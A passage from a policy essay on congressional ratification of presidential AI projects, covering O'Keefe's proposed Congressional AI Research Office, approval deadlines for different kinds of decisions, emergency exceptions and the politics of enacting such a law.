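O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with separate majority and minority staffs, so that each party has experts it trusts, and some shared nonpartisan staff. Some of the staff would hold security clearances and work on secure computers. The office would check the executive branch's tests, run some of its own and let members try prototypes. O'Keefe does not want Congress to rely on the executive branch's AI testing bodies, because they answer to the President, whose proposal Congress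 would be judging.

The office could not do all this in the committees' 15 days, so its staff would need access during development. O'Keefe expects agencies to brief committees at that stage and ask them which tests to run. The notice should then contain few surprises. If the President started a project without that preparation, members who felt unable to judge it could vote no and invite a new proposal.

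O'Keefe concedes that a polarized Congress might handle this work badly and weaken the government's ability to act. Better staff would not solve that problem, because a lack of expert advice was not why House leaders blocked votes on Yemen and tariffs.

### Decisions faster than the clock

The 1973 war powers procedure gives the first chamber 18 days, and the design above gives both chambers 25 days from the start of a project. By the time Congress voted, the AI system in the President's notice might already be out of date. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research, according to Reason.

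Approval should therefore cover any version of the system within set limits on computing power, permitted uses and who may operate it. O'Keefe similarly suggests that Congress allow security fixes and better interfaces in advance but forbid new and riskier uses. The project could then improve its system and would need a new vote only to go beyond the limits.

A 60-day grace period suits a construction project better than a system that can act within minutes. An AI that searched government records for crimes could investigate thousands of a President's opponents before either committee had met. A vote on day 25 could stop the program but could not undo those investigations. The three kinds of decision therefore need different rules:

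| Decision | When approval is due | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a national AI project | Within 60 days | Building takes months, so Congress can still stop it early |
| Using AI in policing, prosecution or domestic military operations | Before use begins | The harm may be quick and hard to reverse |
| Taking emergency control of a company | Within 60 days, then every year | The President may have to act at once |

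O'Keefe would let agencies test systems without prior approval from Congress, so the law would have to define "testing". O'Keefe considers this manageable, but past cases suggest it may be harder. An administration could call a nationwide program a pilot, and a friendly majority could agree, much as the Senate agreed that there were no hostilities with Venezuela. A limit on the number of real people a test may affect would be easier to check than a description of its purpose.

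Some emergencies require action before Congress can vote. The law could let the President shut down, isolate or secure a dangerous system without approval. It could also allow an urgent new use, such as defending power grids against a cyberattack, without approval for seven days, but only once per emergency. Congress would probably not vote within the week, but the authority would end anyway. If the President misused the system on the first day, Congress could only investigate and punish the misuse afterward.

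### Getting the law enacted

A ratification regime would limit the President's power, and he could veto it. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over a veto, but the Democratic majorities that take over in January 2027 will be far short of the two-thirds needed to override one. Roll Call reported that Trump has spoken against what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Supporters might have to attach the requirement to a defense or spending bill that he wants, as lawmakers did with limits on US activities in Yemen.

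The law might win more support if it started with one kind of decision. Casar has said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI, could attract Republicans in the new Congress, according to Reason. A similarly narrow bill could require congressional approval only for a national AGI project. Members of both parties could vote for it without knowing which President would first need their approval. Once a project exists, its supporters will have a reason to oppose the requirement. Until Congress enacts it, the project can continue without approval.
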